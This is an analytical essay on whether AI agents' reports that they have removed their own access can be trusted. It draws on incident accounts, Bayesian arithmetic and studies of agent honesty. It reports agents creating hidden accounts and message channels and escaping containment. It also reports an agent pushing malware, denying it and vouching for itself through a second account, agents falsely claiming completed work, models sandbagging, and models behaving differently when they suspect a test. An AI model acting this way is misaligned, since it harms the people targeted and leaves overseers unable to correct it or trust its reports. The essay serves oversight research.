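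According to OpenAI's table, at 17:11, before responders began stopping the runs, somebody deleted pods (groups of running programs) and storage volumes that agents had created, and "cleanup" followed. The entry doesn't show who did this. If it was an agent, this was the only clean-up by an agent in the incident, and it seems to have been incomplete. An administrator account that an agent had created at 16:48 was still there that night, and responders had more pods to remove.

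### The second clean-up, from 20 July

In the first hours of 20 July, responders terminated six pods that models had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had made. OpenAI's table of key events lists the creation of only one administrator account after the first rebuild. A responder who traced the alert to that account and removed only that account would have left about twenty others.

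These totals count only what responders found. OpenAI says it removed "known footholds" and restored "known compromised worker nodes" from clean copies. It then started to rebuild the whole cluster, along with its database and storage. A rebuild gets rid of leftovers that nobody has found, as long as nothing responders carry over to the new system brings one back. Software flaws had come back this way in the first rebuild. This time OpenAI also blocked ExploitGym from running, cut most of the research environment's outgoing connections, and eventually removed the package service from that environment.

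A rebuild at OpenAI could not remove material the agents had stored elsewhere. They had found the password or key to a stranger's account at an outside storage company exposed online, and from 9 to 13 July they used the account to store files and more credentials. Responders preserved the files before removing them from the account, and found Hugging Face credentials among them. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face about these credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, and the two companies realised they might be investigating the same incident. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face three days earlier, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe.

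By looking beyond its own systems, OpenAI got a list of credentials to report and an explanation of what had happened, neither of which it would have found by searching only the rebuilt cluster.

### A checkpoint on 29 July

The models were still a problem. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all jobs involving the prototype's model family, and OpenAI had locked the family's weights. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the prototype and models derived from it. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its first public disclosure to say that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it.

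The next day, OpenAI found another checkpoint from the same family and shut it down. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. A long training run can produce many checkpoints, and each can run as a separate model.

The public statement of 28 July may still have been correct, because it covered one prototype and the checkpoint could have been a different member of the family. The report of 23 July was incomplete, since it covered the whole family. Readers of the public statement could not have noticed this difference, and would reasonably have concluded that nothing similar was still running.

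OpenAI describes the checkpoint as "low-traffic", which may be why the search missed it, since people looking for a model in use tend to find the busy copies first. A better check would start with a list of every checkpoint saved from the family's training runs and compare it with every model loaded on the company's servers, including idle ones. Someone would also have to look for copies that researchers had made under other names.

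A forgotten checkpoint doesn't by itself give anyone access to a server, but if a researcher gives it a new task, it may behave like the model that caused the trouble. OpenAI has since moved the model family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the "available copies" from their original locations and begun to replace the encryption keys. The evidence probably doesn't support the stronger claim that OpenAI removed every copy.

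### What OpenAI changed

By 18 August, when OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, the rights an account holds even when it doesn't need them. Both changes make a future clean-up easier because they leave fewer places where agents can meet and fewer credentials to find. OpenAI also required stronger isolation for any job that runs model-written code, and many jobs remained paused until they met the new standard.

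OpenAI extended monitoring to all training and evaluation that involves tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. If a severe alert comes in and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. By November it was monitoring every internal use of its models with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

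To address the behaviour itself, OpenAI now rewards new models in training for recognising a broken task and stopping. It is also building exercises that teach them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. OpenAI withdrew the prototype instead of trying to retrain it and return it to work. This was safer because a retrained model might still have kept the behaviour even if it did well in tests.

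OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (getting models to behave as intended) as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

Events in the autumn support them. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in its network filtering, and that the kill switch failed. Eight days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind on their most advanced models. Its draft guidelines cover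 how to investigate incidents.

OpenAI then built a training environment with no live internet connection and had its strongest models attack it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated 23 October, reports findings that include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and communication between agents on supposedly isolated tasks. More than three months after the first clean-up, the message channel was still among the hardest gaps to close, but by then OpenAI had testers looking for it.

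## What an agent's report of success is worth as evidence

An agent that cleans up after itself can miss things just as OpenAI's responders did, and the operator usually hears about the result from the agent. A sceptic would give the agent's report very little weight, for these reasons:

1. The report comes from the agent whose conduct is in question.
2. A report is evidence only so far as it would have been different if the facts had been different.
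3. An agent that is mistaken, careless or deceptive says "all removed", and so does an honest agent that has succeeded.
4. The words "all removed" therefore prove little by themselves.

The argument is fairly sound, but its conclusion applies only to the verdict "all removed", not to the rest of the report. How weak that verdict is as evidence depends on how often agents admit that a job is unfinished, which researchers have measured for other kinds of task.

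### Reporting on oneself

An agent's list of what it created is useful even to an operator who distrusts the agent completely, because the operator can look for each item. If the build-server agent reports that it created a second key on the fourth day, the operator can revoke a key that was missing from the operator's own records.

A report that says only "All removed" gives the operator nothing specific to check. It is also the kind of report most exposed to the main weakness of self-reporting, which is that a single error can spoil both the work and the report. If an agent's notes omit a key, even an honest agent will neither revoke that key nor mention it. Someone who lists the keys at the cloud provider may make mistakes too, but has no particular reason to miss that key. A second agent that starts from the same notes probably will miss it.

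### How far the risk falls

The claim that a report is evidence only if it varies with the facts is hard to dispute, because it follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Call a case unclean (*U*) if residual access remains and clean (*C*) if none does, and let *S* be the event that the agent says "all removed". The operator starts with some estimate P(*U*), the prior. After the report, the probability of residual access is:

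P(*U* | *S*) = P(*S* | *U*) P(*U*) / [P(*S* | *U*) P(*U*) + P(*S* | *C*) P(*C*)]

If the agent is equally likely to say "all removed" whether or not it has removed all its access, the report shouldn't change the operator's estimate of the probability that the access is gone.

Suppose that the prior probability of residual access is 10%, and that the agent reports "all removed" after 98% of the clean-ups that removed all access and 60% of those that didn't. Out of 1,000 clean-ups, it reports "all removed" for 60 of the 100 that leave residual access and 882 of the other 900. So 60 of its 942 reports of success are false, and a report of success lowers the probability of residual access from 10% to about 6.4%.

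Now suppose the agent usually doesn't know when it has left something behind, and therefore says "all removed" in 95% of unclean cases. Then 95 of 977 such reports are false, and the operator learns almost nothing from the report because the risk is still about 9.7%.

The same calculation shows how far honesty can reduce the risk. If an agent always admits residual access it knows about, it wrongly reports success only when it doesn't know. Let *u* be the share of cases with residual access in which that happens. A report of success then multiplies the odds of residual access by *u*. With a prior risk of 10%, the odds are 1 to 9, and a *u* of 0.95 lowers them to 0.95 to 9, a risk of about 9.5%. Training for honesty can't reduce the risk further unless the agent also gets better at finding the access it left.

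The prior of 10% is only an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The build-server agent created four things that the operator had no record of, so a prior of 50% might be more sensible there, and a report of success from the 60% agent would reduce that to about 38%. For an agent that spent an hour in a test account with one short-lived token, the operator might start at 1% and end at 0.6%. Accepting that agent's word would be reasonable, but mainly because the risk was already low before the report.

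### The reply that most agents are honest

Agents seem to tell the truth most of the time. Yang and colleagues compared agents' work reports from a random sample of real programming sessions with records of what the agents had done, and found no false or unsupported claim in 273 of 435 reports. Someone might therefore object that a report of success is probably true.

The conclusion is also correct, but it doesn't help the operator much. In the example above, the 60% agent's reports of success are true 93.6% of the time, and the 95% agent's are true 90.3% of the time. A script that printed "all removed" after every job without checking would be right 90% of the time. An agent's record of true reports mostly reflects how often its clean-ups succeed. To know what a report is worth, the operator needs to know what the agent says in the unclean cases, because an agent can have a good overall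 record even if it often falsely reports success in them.

An agent's admission of a problem is much stronger evidence than its assurance of success. The 60% agent reports a problem in 58 of the 1,000 cases, and residual access remains in 40 of them, so an admission raises the probability of residual access from 10% to 69%. An operator who acts on every admission from this agent would deal with 40 of the 100 cases of residual access, compared with only 5 for the 95% agent. Most of the benefit of asking for a report comes from these admissions, and an operator who punishes them would lose it.

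### How often agents admit a gap

Smyth and colleagues come closest to measuring the figure needed for the calculation. They gave twelve models five reviewing tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs, and asked each agent to state how it had scoped its review. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. A separate model then compared the agent's final report with the list of unread files.

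In the 774 runs that left a file unread, agents claimed a complete review 409 times, did not mention the gap 213 times and admitted it 152 times. The last column below counts silence as a report of "all removed", as a busy operator probably would, and shows how much of a 10% risk would remain if the same rates applied to removing access.

| Model | Claimed a complete review | Kept silent | Admitted the gap | Risk after the report |
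|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% | 6.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.7% | 13.3% | 35.0% | 6.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% | 7.9% |
| Grok-4.6 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% | 9.8% |
| All twelve models | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 8.4% |

The percentages for the agents' reports are shares of incomplete runs. The 60% and 95% in the earlier example are close to the figures for the best and worst models here. Grok-4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim but often did not mention the gap, so an operator who demanded a plain statement about completeness might learn more from its reports than you would expect from these figures.

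In most of these false reports, the agent claimed something it had never checked. Smyth and colleagues deliberately avoid judging intent, but they measured the consequences by planting defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, but anyone reading their reports would have known to look further.

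Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more likely to disclose that a review was incomplete. In a further 1,200 runs, the researchers required or forbade the use of sub-agents. Runs with sub-agents covered more files, but when a review remained incomplete, the agents failed to disclose this in 83% to 100% of their reports, depending on the model.

These rates could be too high for self-revocation. Smyth and colleagues built large, demanding collections because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and an agent with five things to remove has a much smaller job. The rates could also be too low, because the agents in these tests had a record of which files they had opened and could have answered honestly. An agent that has lost its notes about a second key has no such record, and would say "all removed" about as often as it does after a real success.

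### Real work and false conclusions

A false report often comes with evidence of work the agent really did. Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of their 435 sampled reports (37%), and 100 of those contained more than one. A report can contain a wrong detail and still be right about the outcome, so 37% isn't the rate of false verdicts. In the cases they describe, the agent usually edited something, ran a test or received a success message, then drew a conclusion that the evidence didn't support. The table pairs some of these cases with similar errors an agent could make when removing access.

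| The agent's claim | What had happened | A similar error when removing access |
|---|---|---|
| The repaired service was "deployed and healthy" | The health check covered an older version, and the new one had not started | Testing a different key from the one that matters |
| A code check was "all clean" | The agent had kept only a line showing that the check ran | Taking an issuer's success code as proof that it revoked the right token |
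| A plugin "should start normally" | The agent had tested it with a stand-in for the real program, and it hung when the user tried it | Testing a revocation in a trial account |
| A search would now show all serious findings | The agent had raised a default limit from 100 to 20,000, but the search page still asked for 100 | Removing a permission that another rule still grants |

In each case the agent mistook one result for another or claimed something it had not checked. The evidence in these reports makes them more convincing than a bare "done", and an operator who sees a genuine success message may not check any further.

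Shapira and colleagues found the same pattern outside programming. In several of their eleven case studies, agents reported a task as complete when the state of the system did not match the report. The closest case to a false report of revocation is Ash's claim to have deleted the secret email. This was probably a mistake rather than concealment, because Ash acted with the researcher's approval.

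Comparing a report with the agent's transcript catches many of these errors. Yang and colleagues built a detector, based on the model GPT-6 Astra, that checks each claim in a report against the transcript. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it found 60%. But people had labelled the claims by reading the same transcripts, so these figures don't cover errors that the transcripts can't reveal. If an installer stored a login on the build server and nothing in the transcript showed it, the detector would have nothing to check the report against.

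### When the agent gives up its tools

An agent that revokes its own access gives up its tools in the process, which may make its reports less reliable. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) tests whether agents report their progress correctly while they work. In one test, the researchers withdrew a tool that the agent needed for an unfinished step and assigned the step to another system. This brought the step no closer to completion, but the rate at which agents falsely reported it as complete rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine deployments.

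If agents said "all removed" in 6.2% of cases where some access remained, their report would be strong evidence, lowering an estimated 10% risk of remaining access to about 0.7%. At 64.4%, the estimate would fall only to about 6.8%. An operator therefore can't assume that a model that reports reliably on ordinary jobs will do so at the end of a clean-up. The researchers tested losing the tool and handing over the step together, so the result doesn't separate their effects. Both conditions are likely in self-revocation, because an agent may reasonably assume that the operator or the partner's service will deal with whatever it can no longer reach.

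A sensible precaution is to ask for the agent's list before it gives up its last key, while it can still look things up.

### A false claim of repair

Most of the false reports so far look like errors or carelessness. The clearest case of deliberate deception comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in one of its hacking exercises acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's invitation-only model Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

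In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent mistook an unconnected open-source project for part of the exercise and proposed a code change (a pull request, or PR) that contained hidden malware. When another user publicly warned about the malware, the agent replied, "Nothing in my PR downloads or executes anything", according to a figure from AISI's technical report reproduced in Willison (2026). The agent then vouched for the code from a second account it controlled and thanked that account for its "independent verification".

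According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent then replaced the malicious part with a new variant while publicly claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake. *UK Cyber Test*, by the software security company Socket, also reports that the agent presented the malware as a development accident. AISI's own summary says, less specifically, that the agent edited its earlier activity to appear harmless. The denial is therefore better documented than the false claim of repair, which rests on secondary accounts of the technical report.

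The agent had changed the code, but the change didn't make the code safe. Anyone who checked only whether the agent had made the change would have confirmed its account. A human maintainer refused the proposal, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The case shows that an agent can claim to have fixed something when it knows it hasn't, but there are several reasons not to generalise from it. The agent was deceiving outsiders, and AISI could read its reasoning, so this wasn't a false report to its operator. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a faulty task description led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. The missing filters probably explain how far the attack got better than they explain the lies, because they are meant to block dangerous requests, not to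 make an agent truthful. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, so 10 in 122 is a poor guide to how often agents deceive anyone.

One agent in the exercise also left accounts and other material on the code-hosting site GitHub, with instructions for using them, and later agents found and used them. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what remained.

### Asking the agent directly

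At first, AISI could not say how far the agent had understood that its targets were real. If the agent thought they were characters in an exercise, its lies would be closer to moves in a game. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues examined this question at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Their results are also relevant to whether an operator can settle doubts about a report by questioning the agent.

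The researchers started from a summary of the agent's work just before it submitted the malicious code, and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. A simulator replaced the internet. They then either let the model continue or asked it questions about the maintainer.

As the researchers added more of this information, Mythos 5 more often answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. It still continued the attack in every run with all 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

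An agent's good answers about what it ought to do are therefore weak evidence of what it did. An operator might ask the build-server agent whether it should leave a second key active, get an excellent explanation of why it shouldn't, and still find the key active. The gap between answers and conduct also depends on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models and slight or absent in the others.

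Challenging the agent with evidence may work better, as it did in the cases that Yang and colleagues collected. But they included only cases where an agent admitted its error, so we can't tell from them how often a challenge succeeds. In AISI's exercise, the agent responded to a challenge with a denial.

Järviniemi and colleagues also found a kind of error that is hard to classify as either carelessness or concealment. Mythos 5 often argued, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was simulated. One argument was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding tool, but many human programmers' projects contain one too. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. They think it likely that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that would let it complete its task.

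An agent that reasons like this about its own access might decide that a leftover token had surely expired, and report "all removed" without any plan to deceive. The operator would find nothing suspicious in its reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a similar incident of its own, in which a monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 because the model's bad reasoning made its actions look justified. Their evidence is limited because it comes from hacking exercises in a simulator and depends on what the models wrote about themselves. But it still gives operators less reason to expect that they can tell an honest report from a false one by reading the agent's reasoning.

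Models that did not continue the attack typically did not undo what the agent had already done to the maintainer. An agent that stops doing something harmful may fail to undo it, so it needs to report separately whether it has stopped and whether it has undone what it did.

### Lists of incidents

Collections of incidents show that agents sometimes deceive people about their work, but they can't be used to estimate the rates needed to apply Bayes' rule. METR assesses incidents by how far an agent exceeded its limits and how deceptive it was. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) counts lying to users, discouraging people from investigating a falsehood and erasing evidence as deceptive.

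METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes the cases METR found most interesting among more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating in its own evaluations. The list also includes 24 incidents from public sources, 21 of them from Anthropic's descriptions of its own models. That share probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models compare with others. Two more incidents came anonymously from companies that took part in the pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the risks from agents that the companies use internally. The participants were Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

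Nobody can calculate a rate from such a list, because it leaves out the many jobs that ended with a true report. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that agents cheated most on its hardest tasks, which is a reason to trust a report less when a clean-up has been difficult.

OpenAI's disclosures of September 2026 add little evidence about agents' reports of success, but they show that an operator's own disclosures can be incomplete. On 5 September, the company acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Outside researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The agents wrote where they should not have, which is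 different from misreporting a task, so the episode doesn't fit any of the four ways for "done" to be false. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, which was kept by the wiki rather than by the agents' operator.

### Measuring self-revocation directly

Neither the file reviews nor the programming sessions give the rates for an agent that removes its own access, and Ash's attempt to delete an email is a single case. To measure these rates directly, researchers could give agents an ordinary task in which they create keys, accounts and scheduled jobs, and add a few leftovers that the agents didn't knowingly create. The researchers would then tell each agent to remove all its access and report the result, and would test every item themselves.

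Researchers would need to record separately how often the agent says "all removed" when everything is gone and how often it says so when something remains. It would also help to separate leftover access that appears in the agent's notes or transcript from leftover access that doesn't. A false report despite such a record would point to carelessness or deception. If the agent had no record of the leftover access, improving its search would help more than improving its honesty.

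The report would reduce a 10% risk to 1% only if the agent said "all removed" in no more than about 9% of unclean cases, assuming it said so in the same 98% of clean ones. An agent that admitted the problem in all 33 of 33 unclean cases would meet that standard with 95% confidence. The best model in Smyth and colleagues' tests admitted its gap in 41% of incomplete runs, so on present evidence an operator shouldn't assume that any agent would pass.

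Such a test would be useful only if the agents behaved as they do in ordinary work. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5 but were much more likely to recognise the exercise as a test of their conduct, so their results may not mean that they behave better elsewhere. A test of self-revocation should be easier to disguise than a hacking exercise, because being told to hand back access at the end of a job is normal.

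## Training an agent to report on itself truthfully

When agents left file reviews incomplete, they admitted it only about a fifth of the time, but training may raise that rate. To revoke its own access and report it truthfully, an agent must be willing to give up the access, be honest about whether it has done so, and know about all the access it has. Training can make an agent more willing and honest without giving it that knowledge. If an earlier session left the second key out of the notes, even a willing and honest build-server agent will leave that key active.

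A rough formula shows how much this matters. For a single piece of access, let *k* be the probability that the agent knows about it, *w* the probability that it removes what it knows about, and *h* the probability that it admits to keeping something it knows about. If every removal it attempts succeeds, the probability that the access remains and the operator doesn't hear of it is:

(1 − *k*) + *k*(1 − *w*)(1 − *h*)

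With invented values of 80% for *k*, 90% for *w* and 50% for *h*, the result is 24%. Perfect willingness and honesty would lower it only to 20%. Raising *k* to 95% instead, with willingness and honesty unchanged, would lower it to just under 10%. Developers could raise *k* somewhat by training agents to write down each credential as they create it, but that wouldn't help with a login that an installer stored without the agent noticing.

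### How confession training works

Most work on self-reports has concentrated on honesty. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a single reward combines correctness, helpfulness, style and safety, so a model may earn more by hiding a fault than by mentioning it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty separately. The company trained a version of its model GPT-5 Thinking to write a second report, called a confession, in these steps:

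1. The model answers the user, and the answer earns the usual reward.
2. A system message, which comes from the software and not from the user, asks for a confession.
3. The model lists every explicit and implicit instruction its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.
4. A second model, the judge, scores the confession on whether the list is complete, the assessment accurate and the account of uncertainties full.
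5. This score affects only the reward for the confession. The reward for the answer stays the same, whatever the model confesses.

A model that cheated therefore keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for admitting it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to a tip line that the model can use to turn itself in. OpenAI acknowledges that the method does nothing to discourage the cheating.

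In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model had trouble counting, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to make the letter look right. Its confession reported that it had not met the word counts. A comparable confession from the build-server agent would list "withdraw the partner's authorisation" among the agent's instructions and report that the agent had only deleted its own copy of the token.

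### How many faults go unconfessed

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke faults such as cheating on a test, disobeying instructions and inventing facts. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases.

That figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. An operator needs to know what share of the faults the model failed to confess. That share was 8.8% if the model broke instructions in half of the cases, and 22% if it did so in a fifth of them. At 8.8%, a report of success would lower a 10% risk of residual access to about 1%, and at 22%, to about 2.4%. Both risks are much lower than the 6.3% for the best model in the file reviews.

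The comparison favours confessions, though, because OpenAI's model was reporting on an answer it had just written, while an agent at the end of a long project has to report on weeks of work. OpenAI also found that almost all the unconfessed faults came from confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. This is reassuring about deception but less so about forgotten keys, because an agent that forgets a key also doesn't realise it has made a mistake.

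Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. A judge sorted each confession into one of five categories, ranging from a plain admission that the model had broken an instruction to a denial. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, but after misbehaving, the trained model was more likely to admit the failure plainly, while the untrained one often said it was unsure.

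Results on one test seemed to get worse after training. In that test, the model had a reason to fail on purpose, because a score above 50% would stop the developers from deploying it. The trained model often admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say why. An operator could probably accept this kind of omission, since knowing that a key is still active matters more than knowing why the agent kept it.

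### Whether the agent can fool the judge

The judge of an agent's confessions is also a model, and an agent that can learn to fool the judge of its answers might learn to fool this one too. Barak and colleagues reply that the judge can be fallible, as long as honesty is the easier way to earn the reward. On a hard programming task, a model may have a 10% chance of solving the problem and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so trying to trick them earns more reward on average. In the confession, it only has to show how it tricked them. If a false denial would fool the judge half the time, honesty earns more on average when the judge accepts a true admission more than half the time.

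One test used a judge that was bad at counting words to grade both the answers and the confessions. As training went on, the model's answers got better at fooling the judge, while its confessions became more accurate and eventually reported nearly 100% of its failures.

The argument is convincing for word counts, because the judge can see the whole letter. It is weaker for self-revocation, because a judge that reads only the final session can't see a key the agent created in an earlier one. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of false reports of "all removed", which look just like true ones, and 90% of true admissions that a key remains. Training would then push the agent towards reporting "all removed", even if its notes mentioned the key.

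OpenAI's judge works without any outside record of what happened. Barak and colleagues count this as an advantage, because developers can then add confessions to all of a model's reinforcement learning instead of only to special honesty exercises. For self-revocation, giving up some of that convenience would probably be worthwhile. In a simulated company, the developers know which keys exist, so the judge could compare the agent's list with the issuer's records. An agent that searched for forgotten keys before reporting would then score higher than one that relied on its memory, so training would improve the agent's knowledge as well as its honesty.

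### Faults the agent doesn't recognise

AISI got much poorer results when it asked models about their conduct. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), it gave models hacking exercises with set limits, and every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. When asked whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, the models didn't consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often described it as allowed, which AISI thinks may have been a genuine misunderstanding.

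These results could differ from OpenAI's partly because OpenAI had trained its model to confess. It is also easier to tell whether a sentence has 12 words than whether an agent has stayed within the limits of a hacking exercise, which leave some room for interpretation. An agent can therefore know exactly what it did without recognising it as a fault.

The same could happen on the build server. The agent may remember copying a token into its notes but not think of a notes file as a form of access. It could then honestly answer no to "Do you still have any access?" It would probably mention the token if asked to list every credential it created, received or copied, and where each one is now. Barak and colleagues concede a similar limitation, that a model may answer honestly when asked about something but not confess to things nobody thought to ask about.

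The timing of the operator's request also matters. Within a session, the model writing the confession can draw on the internal computations behind its earlier work, including some it never put into words. Barak and colleagues don't yet know how much this access improves a confession, but the model loses it when the session ends. An operator would therefore do better to request a list at the end of every session, and store it where the agent can't change it, than to ask once after three weeks.

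### Training a separate reporter

OpenAI trains the same weights to do the work and to confess, so honesty training could in theory make the model worse at its work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting an honest persona into an adapter, a small set of additional weights that software can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the agent works, and the operator switches it on for the report. Training the adapter therefore can't change how the agent behaves while working, which means it also can't make the agent more willing to give up its access.

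*Split Personality Training* also summarises an encouraging result from 2025. Li and colleagues trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and the models became more likely to admit hidden goals in tests designed to draw them out, even though nobody had trained them to do that. Agents might likewise become more honest about leftover access without much training on clean-ups, but only about access they know about.

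### When a model suspects a test

Training seems to improve conduct, at least in tests. *AI safety at the frontier: paper highlights, September '25* summarises an experiment that trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, against covert actions such as sabotage and deception. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. In some of the remaining cases, a model discussed the rules it had learned, broke them anyway, and misquoted them to justify itself.

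Anthropic reports that, in tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, its model Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). These tests measure whether a model takes access it shouldn't have, so they are only indirect evidence that it would hand back access it was given.

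Good conduct in a test may not carry over to real work if the model can tell the two apart. In the experiment with o3 and o4-mini, the share of cases in which o4-mini mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 0.9% to 5.5% after training. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility far more often, in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

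A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, and a model that believes it may still behave as it would anywhere else. Anthropic's audits come closer to measuring an effect. Investigators examined the model's internal activity, and a judge scored whether awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge scored it as having done so in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. AISI and Anthropic also disagree about whether newer models behaved better in AISI's hacking exercise because of improved training or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts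 to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

If a model passed all 1,000 tests of self-revocation, its failure rate under those conditions would be below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. A sceptic might count only the tests in which the model never considered that it was being tested. If the model considered this in 96% of tests, which is AISI's rate, only 40 tests would count, and passing them all would only show that the failure rate is below about 7%. The sceptic's rule is probably too strict, but nobody has published the measurements that would show by how much.

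An operator could partly avoid the problem by testing during real work, for example by adding a harmless extra key to some ordinary projects and checking whether the agent reports it. An agent that suspected such a key was a test would have to be equally careful with every other key it found.

### What developers ask of their models

In the constitution that sets out how Claude should behave, Anthropic asks the model to act the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested (quoted by cheema). OpenAI presents confessions as a step towards models that follow its rules and report their actions truthfully.

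*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) describes the draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that Microsoft published that month for its own models. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

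An agent's willingness to shut down covers only part of what an operator needs at the end of a project. The build-server agent could accept shutdown at once and still leave its nightly job running. The rule about failing a task may be more useful here. If the agent lacks permission to withdraw the partner's authorisation, it should report that it couldn't finish, so the operator can withdraw the authorisation directly.

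Such rules can also make an agent less likely to find what it left behind. An agent that stays strictly within its permissions won't search accounts it has no right to enter, even if an earlier session left a key there. That restraint is desirable, but someone with wider permissions then has to search those accounts.

### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act, so an operator who can read it doesn't have to rely on the final report alone. It can help distinguish a lie from a mistake. If the agent wrote "the second key is still active" shortly before it reported "all removed", the operator knows that the false report wasn't simply an oversight. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) notes that reading the chain of thought has helped researchers catch cheating during training and see whether a model had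 detected that it was being tested.

Barak and colleagues made a first comparison of how well a monitor, a program that looks for misconduct, works with a model's written reasoning and with its confessions. In many of their tests, the monitor did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, though in some the confession helped. Some of these tests are a poor fit for confessions because they measure whether a factor such as a hint or bias influenced the model, not whether it did anything wrong. Confessions also work even when a model writes no reasoning.

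*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended monitoring written reasoning but warned that this misses some misconduct and that its usefulness might be fragile. AISI's work on cheating supports the first warning. Models often wrote nothing about the cheating, and Claude Opus 4.7, which controls how much it writes, rarely wrote any reasoning for the action. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that written reasoning can also mislead a monitor, citing Mythos 5's invalid arguments that its targets were simulated.

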